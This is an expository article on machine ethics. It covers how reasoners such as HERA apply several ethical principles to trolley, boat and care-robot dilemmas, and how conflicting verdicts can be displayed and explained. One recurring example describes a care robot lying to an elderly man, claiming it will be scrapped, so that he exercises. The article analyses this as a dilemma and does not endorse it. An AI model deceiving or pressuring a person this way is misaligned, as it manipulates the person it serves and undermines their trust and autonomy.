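# Showing and explaining conflicting verdicts from several ethical theories

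## What a reasoner with several ethical theories does

Machine ethics is the branch of computer science concerned with programs that reason about right and wrong. Its standard example is the runaway trolley, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A trolley is about to run over five people. A bystander can throw a switch to turn it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. A utilitarian rule, which favors the action with the best total outcome, requires the bystander to throw the switch. A rule against causing harm forbids it, because the person on the sidetrack would otherwise have lived. People disagree about the case too, so a programmer cannot look up the right answer. A program that uses both rules reaches conflicting verdicts and still has to tell its user something.

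A multi-theory reasoner judges the same case by several ethical principles and keeps the answers separate, whereas many designers have avoided conflicting answers by giving the program a single rule. An ethical principle here is a rule precise enough for a program to apply, usually a simplified version of one ethical theory. Its answer about one act in one case is a verdict, which can be permitted, forbidden or not applicable. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2020) sort the underlying theories into three families in *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*. Consequentialist theories judge an act by its consequences, deontological theories by its intrinsic value or by the intentions and means behind it, and hybrid theories by some of both.

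HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library for building such reasoners, and several later systems build on it. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (2017), HERA's makers, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, gave three reasons for equipping a robot with more than one principle. An act that several principles permit may be acceptable to more people. When the principles conflict, the robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate, and ask the humans what they think is right. Designers can also model different characters by giving robots different moral views.

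These are arguments for a design, not experimental results, and they support rather different machines. Robots with different characters need only one principle each. The hope of pleasing more people is a reason to look for acts that the principles agree on. Only the argument from uncertainty implies something for the robot to do in front of a user when the principles disagree.

Bentzen (2016), in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, had earlier used much the same principles differently, arguing that different contexts call for different ones. A Pareto principle, which looks for improvements that leave nobody worse off, suits most civilian robots, including autonomous vehicles. Robots in disasters or military service may have to act on the less strict principle of double effect or even, in very remote cases, on simple utilitarianism. A robot that chose its principle by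 context would have no conflict to report, but it would need a criterion for telling the contexts apart. Bentzen acknowledges that a precise criterion is difficult to find.

### The trolley as a causal agency model

HERA cannot apply a principle to a story told in English. It needs a causal agency model, a formal description of the case: the available acts, what each causes, what the agent intends, and how good or bad each item is. The format combines Judea Pearl's causal networks with ideas from John Horty's logic of agency. Formally it is a tuple M = (A, C, F, I, u, W), and in the basic version an engineer has to write out all six parts by hand. For the trolley they are:

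- A, the acts: a1 (throw the switch) and a2 (refrain).
- C, the consequences: c1 (the one person dies) and c2 (the five die).
- F, the causal mechanisms, with one equation per consequence: c1 := a1 and c2 := ¬a1. The one dies exactly if the bystander throws the switch, and the five die exactly if the bystander does not.
- I, the intentions behind each act: I(a1) = {a1, ¬c2}. Whoever throws the switch means to throw it and means to keep the five alive. The death of the one is not on the list.
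- u, the utilities, which are positive for good items and negative for bad ones: u(c1) = −1 and u(c2) = −5, with u(¬c1) = +1 and u(¬c2) = +5 when the deaths do not occur. The acts themselves count zero.
- W, the options open to the agent, each of which makes exactly one act true.

Once an option sets the act, the equations determine everything else. They are not allowed to be circular, so the program can first work out the consequences that depend only on acts, then those that depend on these consequences, and so on. The trolley case needs only one step. Throwing the switch makes c1 true and c2 false, for a total of −1 + 5 = +4. Refraining makes c1 false and c2 true, for a total of +1 − 5 = −4.

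The positive numbers for survival are essential for the principle of double effect, which requires the agent to intend some good and the act's effects to add up to more than zero. If survival counted for nothing, throwing the switch would total −1 and involve no intended good, so the principle would forbid it. The positive numbers are not needed to rank the two acts, since −1 against −5 would give the same order.

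### When an act counts as a cause

Two of the principles below depend on what the agent caused, and HERA settles this with a but-for test. A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. In symbols (reading ⊨ as "makes true"), y is a but-for cause of φ under option w, written y ⇝ φ, if and only if

- M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ, so that cause and effect both actually occur, and
- M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ, so that the effect disappears once y is false.

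The expression M{¬y} stands for an intervention. The program sets y to false, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Suppose the bystander throws the switch and the one person dies. If a1 is set to false, the equation c1 := a1 means that person lives, so throwing the switch caused the death. Now suppose the bystander refrains and the five die. Setting a2 to false changes nothing, because a2 appears in no equation and the five deaths depend on a1, which is still false. The test involves an odd case, a bystander who neither throws the switch nor refrains. By this test, refraining did not cause the five deaths, and it never causes anything in a model of this kind.

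Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, present this as a way to express the difference between causing harm and letting it happen. Many moral theories need that difference, but here the modeller has put it in by hand. HERA's definition also accepts a negated act as a cause. If one asks about ¬a1 (not throwing) instead of a2 (refraining), the answer changes. Not throwing counts as a cause of the five deaths, because if ¬a1 were false, the trolley would turn and the five would live. Lindner and colleagues justify the extra variable by arguing that ¬a1 would no longer pick out refraining in a case with more than two options. That is a reasonable point about notation, but it will not persuade a user who thinks that standing by killed the five. That user disagrees with the model, whichever principle the program applies to it.

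The but-for test also gives counterintuitive results when the outcome would have happened anyway. In another of HERA's examples, an overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone aboard unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea. He dies either way, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, although most people would say that the crew killed him. HERA's makers set aside more elaborate definitions as unnecessary for their purposes. There is also no standard account to adopt. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) describes a long run of failed attempts at a widely agreed theory of causation, and weighs counterfactual accounts, which include the but-for test, against accounts based on regularities.

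### Five principles

In all five definitions, a good item has utility above zero and a bad item has utility below zero. Lindner and Möllney's formal definition of "bad" reverses the inequality, evidently by mistake, since the deaths in their example have utility −1.

The total utility of an option w, written U(w), is the sum of the utilities of everything that holds under w. The utilitarian principle permits w if and only if U(w) ≥ U(w′) for every available option w′. Throwing the switch has a total utility of +4 and refraining has −4, so the principle permits throwing the switch and forbids refraining. Intentions and means don't affect the verdict. Gouiran and Cova (2024) describe utilitarianism as a family of theories, some based on actual consequences and some on expected ones. HERA's rule is a simple member of that family, with a fixed list of consequences and no probabilities.

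The Pareto principle permits an option if and only if no other option dominates it. One option dominates another if it keeps everything good about the other, adds nothing bad, and improves on it somewhere. Let G(w) and B(w) be the sets of good and bad consequences under w. Then w dominates w′ if and only if G(w′) ⊆ G(w) and B(w) ⊆ B(w′), and at least one inclusion is strict. Throwing the switch has the good consequence ¬c2 and the bad consequence c1, while refraining has the good consequence ¬c1 and the bad consequence c2. Neither option dominates, so the principle permits both. It would still permit both if five thousand people were on the main track, because only the signs of the utilities count.

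Bentzen's intuition for the Pareto principle was that a robot should make things better for most of those involved without making them worse for anyone. HERA's models do not represent the people affected, so its version compares consequences. HERA includes the principle alongside the utilitarian one partly because of research on which dilemmas people find difficult. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) predicted that people find a dilemma harder when the utilitarian act does not dominate refraining, as in the trolley case. Their results were preliminary, but HERA's makers take them to show that the two principles give different verdicts in exactly the cases that people find difficult.

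The principle of double effect comes from Catholic theology. It tolerates harm as a side effect of doing good and rules out harm as a means. HERA permits an act a, where ci and cj range over the consequences that a causes, if and only if five conditions hold:

1. The act itself is good or neutral: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. The agent intends nothing bad: for every ci, if the agent intends ci, then u(ci) ≥ 0.
3. The agent intends something good: for some ci, the agent intends ci and u(ci) > 0.
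4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: there are no ci and cj such that ci ⇝ cj, u(ci) < 0 and u(cj) > 0.
5. The good outweighs the bad: the utilities of all the ci add up to more than zero.

Throwing the switch passes. The act is neutral, the bystander intends the survival of the five and not the death of the one, and the utilities sum to +4. It also meets the fourth condition. If an intervention keeps the person on the sidetrack alive, the five still survive, so the death is not a means of saving them. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a bridge into its path. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, show that the five would die without his body on the track, so the push fails the fourth condition. It also fails the first, because they give pushing itself a utility of −1. Refraining from throwing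 the switch causes nothing for the conditions to examine, and HERA's table of verdicts marks it "not applicable".

Writers on double effect disagree about how far the good must outweigh the bad. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) uses a version that requires it to do so "by a large amount", while HERA requires only a positive sum. If there were four people on the sidetrack, throwing the switch would score −4 + 5 = +1, and HERA would still permit it, but the stricter version very likely would not.

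The do-no-harm principle permits an act if and only if the act causes nothing bad: for every consequence c, if u(c) < 0, then a ⇝ c does not hold. It forbids throwing the switch, which causes the death of the one. It always permits refraining, because refraining causes nothing. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, count "do no harm" among the basic elements of an ethics for robots, especially in healthcare, where one might well want a robot to do more than refrain from acting. The 2019 paper on action plans by Lindner and colleagues also defines a stricter rule, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that forbids both causing harm and letting avoidable harm happen. Under that rule, the bystander in the trolley case has no permissible option.

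The act-deontological principle permits an act if and only if the act is not bad in itself, that is, if u(a) ≥ 0. Both acts in the trolley model have utility zero, so the principle permits both. Lindner and Möllney concede that in many textbooks deontology forbids the bystander to act. A modeller who shares the textbook view can reproduce it by giving the act of pulling the lever a negative utility, as the footbridge model does for pushing. The principle therefore contributes very little, since the modeller makes the moral judgement when deciding which acts get a negative utility. Deontology offers much more than this, and *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) derives a separate principle from Kant using the same kind of model.

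The first condition of double effect is the same as the act-deontological principle. Any act that double effect permits therefore also passes the deontological test, so their agreement should not count as independent support for the act. This weakens HERA's first argument, that an act supported by several principles may be acceptable to more people.

### Uncertain values and unexpected verdicts

All five definitions treat what is good as given. Lindner and colleagues relax this assumption with a deliberately silly example in which a robot is uncertain whether to kill three people or bake them a cake. The robot starts with four models, one for each combination of cakes being good or bad and deaths being good or bad, and gives each a probability of 0.25. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The probability that baking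 is permissible ends at 0.80 under both the utilitarian principle and double effect, and at 0.96 under the Pareto principle.

The praise alone leaves the utilitarian figure at its starting value of 0.50, because a good cake could still be worse than the alternative, but it immediately raises the double-effect figure to 0.80. So a robot can both be unsure what is valuable and hold conflicting principles. If it tells a user only that it is "uncertain", the user cannot know whether it means uncertainty about value or a conflict between principles.

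A principle can also give a bad result when nobody doubts the values. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that runs on Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, and follows the principle of double effect. A fire breaks out in the dark, and the occupants need the lights on to see their way out. In the model, having the lights on has a utility of −1, for the electricity, and the occupants' safety has a utility of +10. The house does not evacuate them, because having the lights on is a bad consequence and a causal means to the escape, and the fourth condition forbids bad means however small the harm. In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print, the lights being on is also an intended consequence, so the second condition fails too.

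The developers had written the model themselves but had not foreseen the result, and at first they could not agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, which takes its cost off the causal path to safety. This changes the description of the house but leaves the principle of double effect as it was. They doubt that asking the people affected to approve the rules and the model beforehand would have caught the mistake, since many of them would have missed it too.

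## Laying out the verdicts in a table

The simplest way to report several verdicts on one case is a verdict table, a grid with principles as rows, acts as columns and a verdict in each cell. Lindner and colleagues print one for HERA that covers three dilemmas. Two are the trolley and the overloaded boat. The third involves a care robot that has failed to get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise and eat well. The robot lies, telling him that it will end up in the junkyard unless it succeeds, and this gets him to do his daily exercises.

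| Principle | Trolley: throw switch | Trolley: refrain | Boat: throw man | Boat: refrain | Robot: lie | Robot: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |
| Double effect | permitted | not applicable | permitted | not applicable | forbidden | not applicable |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted | permitted | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

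Some of these cells are surprising, especially in the boat columns, and it takes the models behind them to see where they come from.

### The boat

The boat model has two acts, a1 (throw the man overboard) and a2 (refrain), and three consequences:

- c1 := ¬a1. The boat sinks unless the crew throw the man overboard.
- c2 := a1 ∨ c1. The man dies if the crew throw him overboard or if the boat sinks.
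- c3 := c1. The other three die if the boat sinks.

Utility again depends on the number of deaths, so u(c2) = −1 and u(c3) = −3, with +1 and +3 when the deaths do not occur. The sinking has no utility of its own. A crew that throws the man overboard intends only to save the other three, so I(a1) = {a1, ¬c3}.

Throwing him overboard makes c2 true and c3 false, for a total of −1 + 3 = +2. Refraining makes both true, for a total of −1 − 3 = −4. The utilitarian principle therefore permits throwing him and forbids refraining, as it does with the switch.

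The throw meets all five conditions of double effect, even though getting rid of one man to save the others looks a lot like pushing the big man off the footbridge. Under double effect, only what an act causes counts, and the throw does not cause the man's death, because c2 stays true when an intervention sets a1 to false. The throw does cause the boat to stay afloat and the other three to survive. The act itself is neutral, the crew intend the survival of the three, and the utilities of everything they cause add up to +3.

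The model contains another reason for the verdict, which Lindner and colleagues do not mention. Even if the throw counted as the cause of the man's death, the death would not be a means of saving the others, because whether the boat sinks depends on the throw and not on whether he dies. An intervention that keeps him alive in the water leaves the boat afloat. The sum would fall to +2, but the principle would still permit the throw because the sum is above zero. A user who thinks that the crew used the man as a means will have to dispute the model, which represents getting him off the boat separately from killing him.

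The Pareto row contains a single "forbidden", for refraining in the boat. Throwing the man has one good consequence, ¬c3, and one bad one, c2. Refraining has no good consequences and two bad ones, c2 and c3. In symbols, with w1 for throwing and w2 for refraining:

- G(w2) = ∅ ⊆ {¬c3} = G(w1)
- B(w1) = {c2} ⊆ {c2, c3} = B(w2)

Both inclusions are strict, so throwing dominates refraining and the principle forbids refraining. Refraining in the boat spares nobody, unlike refraining in the trolley case.

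The boat dilemma is also the only one of the three in which no two rows conflict. If the preliminary results in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* hold up, a designer could treat a conflict between the utilitarian row and the Pareto row as a warning that users will find the case hard.

### The lie

The lying dilemma is a causal chain. The lie gives Mr. Smith a false belief (c1 := a1), the belief motivates him (c2 := c1), the motivation leads him to exercise (c3 := c2), and the exercise makes him healthy (c4 := c3). The false belief has a utility of −1, his health +5 and his ill health −5. Of these consequences, the robot intends only his health.

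Lying totals +4 and refraining −5, so the utilitarian principle permits the lie and forbids refraining. The Pareto principle permits both, because lying brings a false belief that refraining avoids, and refraining brings ill health that lying avoids. Double effect forbids the lie. If an intervention sets c1 to false, Mr. Smith stays unhealthy, so the false belief is a bad means to a good end, and the lie would be forbidden even if his health were worth +5,000.

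Lindner and colleagues also offer a model for people who think that lying is wrong in itself, which assigns the −1 to the act of lying instead of to the false belief. Double effect forbids the lie in that model too, but the reason is that the act fails the first condition. The cell looks the same in both cases, so a user cannot tell from it which objection to lying the program applied.

### What the cells leave out

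"Not applicable" is the least clear entry in the table. One can also defend "permitted" or "forbidden" for the same cell. The entry marks refraining, which leaves no act to examine under double effect. Yet Lindner and colleagues also write that double effect permits refraining, both from lying and from throwing the switch. For the lie, their reason is that refraining does not bring anything about. A program that applied the five conditions mechanically would forbid refraining, because an act that causes nothing has no intended good and no positive sum.

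The choice matters most in the lying case, where double effect forbids the lie. If the principle permits refraining, the robot should not lie. If it forbids refraining as well, the robot faces a dilemma with no acceptable option. If it does not apply to refraining, the user learns that lying is wrong but nothing about the alternative. A designer has to settle this before anyone sees the table, and the display should give the reason, for example "not applicable: this option causes nothing that the principle could assess". An empty cell would be worse, because the user could not tell whether the principle was inapplicable or the program had crashed. The do-no-harm principle also needs care in this table, because it permits refraining for the same reason that Lindner and colleagues call double effect inapplicable.

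"Permitted" is ambiguous too. All three principles permit throwing the switch, and a user who looks only at that column will conclude that they agree. They do not. The utilitarian principle forbids refraining, so the bystander must throw the switch. The Pareto principle permits refraining as well, so the bystander may do either. Their disagreement is about whether it is acceptable to stand by, and it appears only in the neighboring column. A designer can bring it out by combining each pair of cells:

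| Principle | Throw the switch | Throw the man | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | required | required | required |
| Double effect | permitted (refraining: not applicable) | permitted (refraining: not applicable) | forbidden (refraining: not applicable) |
| Pareto | optional | required | optional |

An act is "required" if the principle permits it and forbids every alternative, and "optional" if the principle permits both it and some alternative. This version is smaller and makes the conflict over the trolley easy to see. It gets more complicated with three or more acts. If two of them tie for the highest total utility, for instance, the utilitarian principle permits both, requires neither, and forbids the rest.

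Counting rows as votes is a tempting mistake, because the result depends on which principles the table includes. Here, two principles permit the lie and one forbids it. Lindner and colleagues say they chose these three principles because their evaluations of the dilemmas differ, which is a good reason for choosing an illustration but no basis for a vote. HERA's do-no-harm principle forbids the lie, because lying causes a false belief with negative utility. If it replaced the Pareto principle, the count would be two to one against lying, even though Mr. Smith's situation would be the same. A designer who wants to discourage counting should leave out totals, and probably also green and red cells, which make it easy to count at a glance.

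### Degrees of belief in place of verdicts

The cells can contain degrees of belief instead of plain verdicts. HERA can also report how strongly the robot believes that a principle permits an act, which Lindner and colleagues call belief in permissibility. The example of the robot that was unsure about cakes and deaths shows how HERA calculates this value.

The robot assumes that it will see praise with probability 0.8 if something is good and 0.2 if it is not. It assumes that it will see a sanction, meaning an expression of disapproval, with probability 0.8 if something is bad and 0.2 if it is not. After each observation, it multiplies each model's probability by the matching figure and rescales the results to add up to one. Praise for a cake changes the four probabilities to 0.10, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.40. A sanction for a death then gives 0.08, 0.32, 0.02 and 0.08, which add up to 0.50, so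 the robot doubles them.

| Model | Utility of the cake | Utility of three deaths | At the start | After the praise | After the sanction | Principles that permit baking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | −1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 | utilitarian, Pareto |
| M2 | +1 | −3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 | utilitarian, double effect, Pareto |
| M3 | −1 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | none |
| M4 | +1 | +3 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 | double effect, Pareto |

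The belief in permissibility for an act under a principle is the sum of the probabilities of all the models in which that principle permits the act. For baking, this gives

- utilitarian: 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 (M1 and M2)
- double effect: 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 (M2 and M4)
- Pareto: 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.96 (M1, M2 and M4).

The same calculation for killing gives 0.20, 0.20 and 0.36.

The utilitarian and double-effect figures are equal, but they rest on different beliefs. The utilitarian principle permits baking wherever deaths are bad, since baking then has the better total even if cakes are also bad. Double effect permits baking wherever cakes are good, since the agent has to intend something good. The Pareto figure is higher because that principle forbids baking only in M3, where killing is better in every respect. Surprisingly, the Pareto principle also permits killing in M1, where the cake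 and the deaths are different bad things, so neither option dominates. A user who reads that the robot gives a probability of 0.36 to killing three people being permissible will want to know why the principle allows it.

The figures for baking and killing do not have to add up to one, because a principle can permit both acts or neither. The Pareto figures add up to 1.32. The double-effect figures add up to one only because the principle forbids both acts in M1 and permits both in M4, and those two models happen to be equally probable.

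These numbers all reflect doubt about values, not about which theory is right. The 0.80 in the utilitarian row is the probability the robot gives to baking being permissible *if* the utilitarian principle is correct. The robot has no probability for the principle itself. Averaging the three figures for baking would give about 0.85, but would assume without argument that the three principles are equally likely to be correct. A column heading such as "if this principle is right" would help prevent that misreading.

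Some systems do produce a distribution over theories, but with yet another meaning. Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, describe each case by three shares, for consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, which add up to one. They built a benchmark of 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 more specific theories, and trained a program to predict which theory best fits the reasoning in a case. A large share for deontology means that the case depends mainly on duties and rights. It is neither the probability that deontology is true nor a verdict on the act. Three theories with equal shares might all condemn the act or might disagree about it. The shares could help a user choose which rows of a verdict table to focus on, but the user would still need the table to see the verdicts.

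### Weights instead of verdicts

*fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) departs further from the verdict table. This fuzzy ethical decision-making framework always recommends an act and reports how much each principle contributed to the recommendation. "Fuzzy" means that the conditions in its rules can be true to any degree from 0 to 1.

In their example, a competent adult patient refuses the medicine that a care robot brings her. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It rates the severity of her condition and her mental state on scales from 0 to 10, works out the risk of physical harm, and chooses an act to match the risk. Human experts write its rules. Each rule has a certainty factor between 0 and 1 and one or more tags naming the principles behind it. The principles come from biomedical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (doing good) and non-maleficence (avoiding harm).

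The contribution of a principle p to an act a is

Score(p, a) = Σ μ(r) · CF(r),

where the sum covers every rule r that fired in support of a and has the tag p. Here μ(r) is the degree to which the rule fired and CF(r) is its certainty factor. Suppose that the patient is seriously ill but in a good mental state. One rule infers a medium risk, with a certainty of 0.70 and a tag for beneficence. Another goes from medium risk to trying again later, also with a certainty of 0.70, and has tags for both beneficence and autonomy. If both rules fire fully, beneficence scores 1.4, autonomy 0.7 and non-maleficence 0.

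Unlike HERA's table, the profile shows how much each principle counted, so a user can see that beneficence counted for twice as much as autonomy. But it shows only the support for the recommended act, leaving out any objections to that act and all the alternatives. When the risk is high, the robot tries again at once, under a rule tagged with beneficence and non-maleficence. Autonomy then scores zero, although respect for the patient's autonomy is the obvious reason *not* to press her. A score of zero can therefore mean either that a principle has no bearing on the case or that the system has overruled it. A verdict table could show the user the objection by marking "try again now" as "forbidden" in the autonomy row.

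The scores also depend on how the experts divided up their rules. In the example, beneficence scored highest because two rules were tagged with it and all the certainty factors were equal. Counting rows has the same problem, but a score of 1.4 looks more like a measurement than a count of two does.

Dyoub and Lisi do represent open disagreement, but in the part of the framework that tests the system. They compare its output with three "referents", which are formal descriptions of what a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board would accept. In their test case the risk comes to 63.1% and the system recommends trying again now. The referents' thresholds for that level of risk yield a small verdict table:

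| Referent | Accept the refusal | Try again later | Try again now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | not acceptable | acceptable | not acceptable |
| Clinician | not acceptable | not acceptable | acceptable |
| Ethics board | not acceptable | acceptable | not acceptable |

Two of the three referents, the advocate and the board, reject the recommended act, but the profile of contributions does not show this. The clinician expects the same act as the system, but their match scores 0.81, below the clinician's standard of 0.85. The advocate and the board both score 0.49, against standards of 0.75 and 0.80. Under the framework, an output is valid if it satisfies at least one referent, so this output is invalid because it satisfies none.

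Dyoub and Lisi propose raising the scores by adjusting the certainty factors and perhaps adding a rule. That may well be sensible, since experts chose the original factors by judgement. But the advocate and the clinician would still want different things done for the same patient. A nurse deciding whether the robot should go back into the room would arguably find the table of referents more useful than the profile. Dyoub and Lisi demonstrate the framework on a worked case and leave workshops with clinicians, patients and regulators to future work.

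### Whether to add an overall answer

One option for the designer is to put nothing under the table. HERA does not rank its principles, so any overall answer would add a judgement that is not in its output. A bare table suits a user who has time to think and the authority to decide. Lindner and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, talking to their robot IMMANUEL helped some people become aware of their own moral standpoints. This supports a bare table only indirectly, because each of IMMANUEL's stock sentences gives the verdict of one named principle, with a reason.

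Leaving the question open can favor one verdict, though. If a robot at the switch reports that its principles conflict and then waits, the trolley runs over five people. The robot has in effect chosen to refrain, which the utilitarian principle forbids.

Another option is to end with a question to the user, as Lindner and colleagues suggest. The table can make this question more precise. In the trolley case, the utilitarian and Pareto principles differ only about refraining, so the robot should ask whether it is acceptable to stand by when acting would save more lives. In the lying case, it should ask whether one may deceive a man for the sake of his health. The answer identifies the principle that the user finds more convincing here, which a general request for an opinion might not. However, asking takes time, and the robot must decide whom to ask. Mr. Smith has the best claim to be asked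 about the lie, but the robot cannot ask him without revealing it. It would have to ask his family or the care staff, who may not be entitled to answer for him.

The remaining option is to recommend an act. Lindner and colleagues also expect this of a morally competent robot. If people ask it for a recommendation, it should make one and explain in what respect it is justified. The difficulty is finding a rule that turns the rows into a recommendation. A cautious rule would recommend an act that no principle in the table forbids, and treat "not applicable" as no objection. With HERA's three principles, it would recommend throwing the switch and throwing the man overboard. It would recommend nothing about the lie, because double effect forbids lying and the utilitarian principle forbids refraining. If the designer adds the do-no-harm principle, the rule no longer recommends throwing the switch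 either. It still recommends throwing the man overboard, since by the but-for test the throw does not cause his death. So this rule's recommendations also depend on who chose the rows, although adding a principle can only remove recommendations.

Aijaz and colleagues suggest a simpler rule: take the final verdict from a single theory selected by either the user or the system's builder. This settles the conflict by ignoring the other theories. That is reasonable if the user made the selection and knows it, but much less so if the builder made it and the user sees only the result. Dyoub and Lisi's method also yields an answer every time, but experts set its weights in advance, without the patient's input.

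A recommendation makes most sense when the robot has to act at once or the user has asked for advice. The main worry is that users will adopt it without looking at the verdicts above it. Designers can at least print the rule along with the result, as in "Recommended because no principle in this table forbids it", rather than just "Ethical analysis supports throwing the switch". Users can then check the reasoning and argue with it, including the choice of principles.

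## Giving the reasons for a single verdict

A user who wants to dispute the verdicts in a row of the table needs the reasons behind them, and a cell that reads "forbidden" does not give them. For example, double effect forbids the care robot's lie in both models of that case, but for different reasons.

In 2019 Lindner and Möllney gave HERA a way to compute such reasons from the formulas it already uses to judge acts, so nobody has to write explanations by hand for each principle or case. The method explains one verdict under one principle at a time, so a robot with three principles would run it once for each.

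### From a formula to its reasons

HERA stores each principle as a general condition. To judge an act, it fills in the acts and consequences of the case and checks whether the resulting formula is true. Under the act-deontological principle, the formula for refraining is ¬Bad(a2), "refraining is not bad". Most formulas are much longer, so quoting one in full would be accurate but hard to follow. Lindner and Möllney therefore look for the smallest parts of the formula that account for the verdict.

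They use two ideas from propositional logic. An example formula is φ = p ∧ (q ∨ r), which is true if p is true and at least one of q and r is true.

- A prime implicant is a smallest set of statements that together guarantee φ. There are two here, p ∧ q and p ∧ r. The longer p ∧ q ∧ r also guarantees φ, but it is not prime, because either q or r is superfluous.
- A prime implicate is a smallest "or" statement that φ guarantees, where a single statement also counts. There are again two, p and q ∨ r. If either of them is false, so is φ.

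A sufficient reason is a prime implicant that is true in the case at hand. Suppose that p and q are true and r is false. Then p ∧ q is the only sufficient reason, because p ∧ r is false. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) uses the same definition for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Lindner and Möllney point out that an ethical principle is also a classifier, since it sorts acts into permissible and impermissible.

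A necessary reason is a fact about the case without which the verdict would have been the opposite. The program finds these reasons by adjusting the prime implicates to the case. In the example, p is necessary, and so is q, because r is false and q ∨ r would be false without q. If r were also true, φ would still be true without q, and only the disjunction q ∨ r would be necessary.

The last kind of reason, the INUS reason, combines these two. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1965 that when people cite a cause, they usually mean an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition (INUS, from the initials). HERA uses a weaker version, which requires only a necessary reason that is part of a sufficient one. Under Mackie's full definition, the deontological verdict would have no INUS reason, because ¬Bad(a2) is sufficient by itself. To find INUS reasons in the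 weaker sense, the program takes each necessary reason and checks whether some sufficient reason contains all of its statements.

### One person on each track

Lindner and Möllney's example is a symmetric trolley problem, with person 1 on the main track and person 2 on the sidetrack. The bystander can pull the lever (a1) or refrain (a2). Person 1 dies unless the bystander pulls the lever (d1 := ¬a1), and person 2 dies if the bystander pulls it (d2 := a1). Each death has a utility of −1 and each survival +1, so both acts have the same total utility and the utilitarian principle permits both. The do-no-harm principle permits refraining but forbids pulling the lever.

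If the bystander refrains, person 1 dies and person 2 survives. The principle has to check both events, since nothing in the formula settles in advance which of them are bad. Leaving out events that do not happen, the formula for refraining is

φ = (¬Bad(d1) ∨ ¬Causes(a2, d1)) ∧ (¬Bad(¬d2) ∨ ¬Causes(a2, ¬d2)).

In words, either person 1's death is not bad or refraining does not cause it, and the same goes for person 2's survival. Taking one statement from each bracket gives four prime implicants:

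| Prime implicant | True in this case? |
|---|---|
| ¬Causes(a2, d1) ∧ ¬Causes(a2, ¬d2) | yes |
| ¬Causes(a2, d1) ∧ ¬Bad(¬d2) | yes |
| ¬Bad(d1) ∧ ¬Causes(a2, ¬d2) | no, person 1's death is bad |
| ¬Bad(d1) ∧ ¬Bad(¬d2) | no, person 1's death is bad |

The last two contain misprints in Lindner and Möllney's paper. Möllney's (2019) bachelor's thesis on the same method, *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien*, has the right pattern in its analysis of the ordinary trolley case. The first two implicants are the sufficient reasons.

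The prime implicates are the two brackets of φ. To turn the first into a necessary reason, the program negates it, which gives Bad(d1) ∧ Causes(a2, d1), one way refraining could have been wrong. Person 1's death is already bad, so the program drops Bad(d1) and keeps Causes(a2, d1) as the only change needed. Negating this gives the necessary reason ¬Causes(a2, d1), "refraining does not cause person 1's death". The program drops nothing from the second bracket. Refraining does not cause person 2's survival and the survival is not bad, so both facts would have to change to make refraining wrong in this way.

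Only the first necessary reason is part of a sufficient reason (it is part of both), so HERA gives it as the short explanation.

For pulling, φ is false. The program negates the formula and looks for reasons why the negation is true:

¬φ = (Bad(d2) ∧ Causes(a1, d2)) ∨ (Bad(¬d1) ∧ Causes(a1, ¬d1)).

Each bracket is a prime implicant, but only the first is true, since person 1's survival is not bad. The first bracket is therefore the one sufficient reason, and each of its halves is a necessary reason. In English, the results for the two verdicts are:

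| Kind of reason | Do-no-harm permits refraining because ... | Do-no-harm forbids pulling because ... |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | refraining causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival; *or* refraining does not cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival is not bad | person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it |
| Necessary | refraining does not cause person 1's death; *also* person 2's survival is either not bad or not an effect of refraining | person 2's death is bad; *also* pulling causes person 2's death |
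| Necessary part of a sufficient reason | refraining does not cause person 1's death | person 2's death is bad; *also* pulling causes person 2's death |

Lindner and Möllney find both short explanations of why pulling is forbidden reasonable. The one about causing the death is better, because "person 2's death is bad" does not separate the forbidden act from the permitted one. Person 1's death is just as bad, yet do-no-harm permits the bystander to refrain and let it happen. The program does not rank the two explanations, so a designer would have to add a ranking.

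### What would have changed the verdict

Negating a necessary reason gives a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have to be different for the verdict to change. For example, if pulling did not cause person 2's death, say because the sidetrack was empty, do-no-harm would permit pulling. If refraining caused person 1's death, do-no-harm would forbid refraining.

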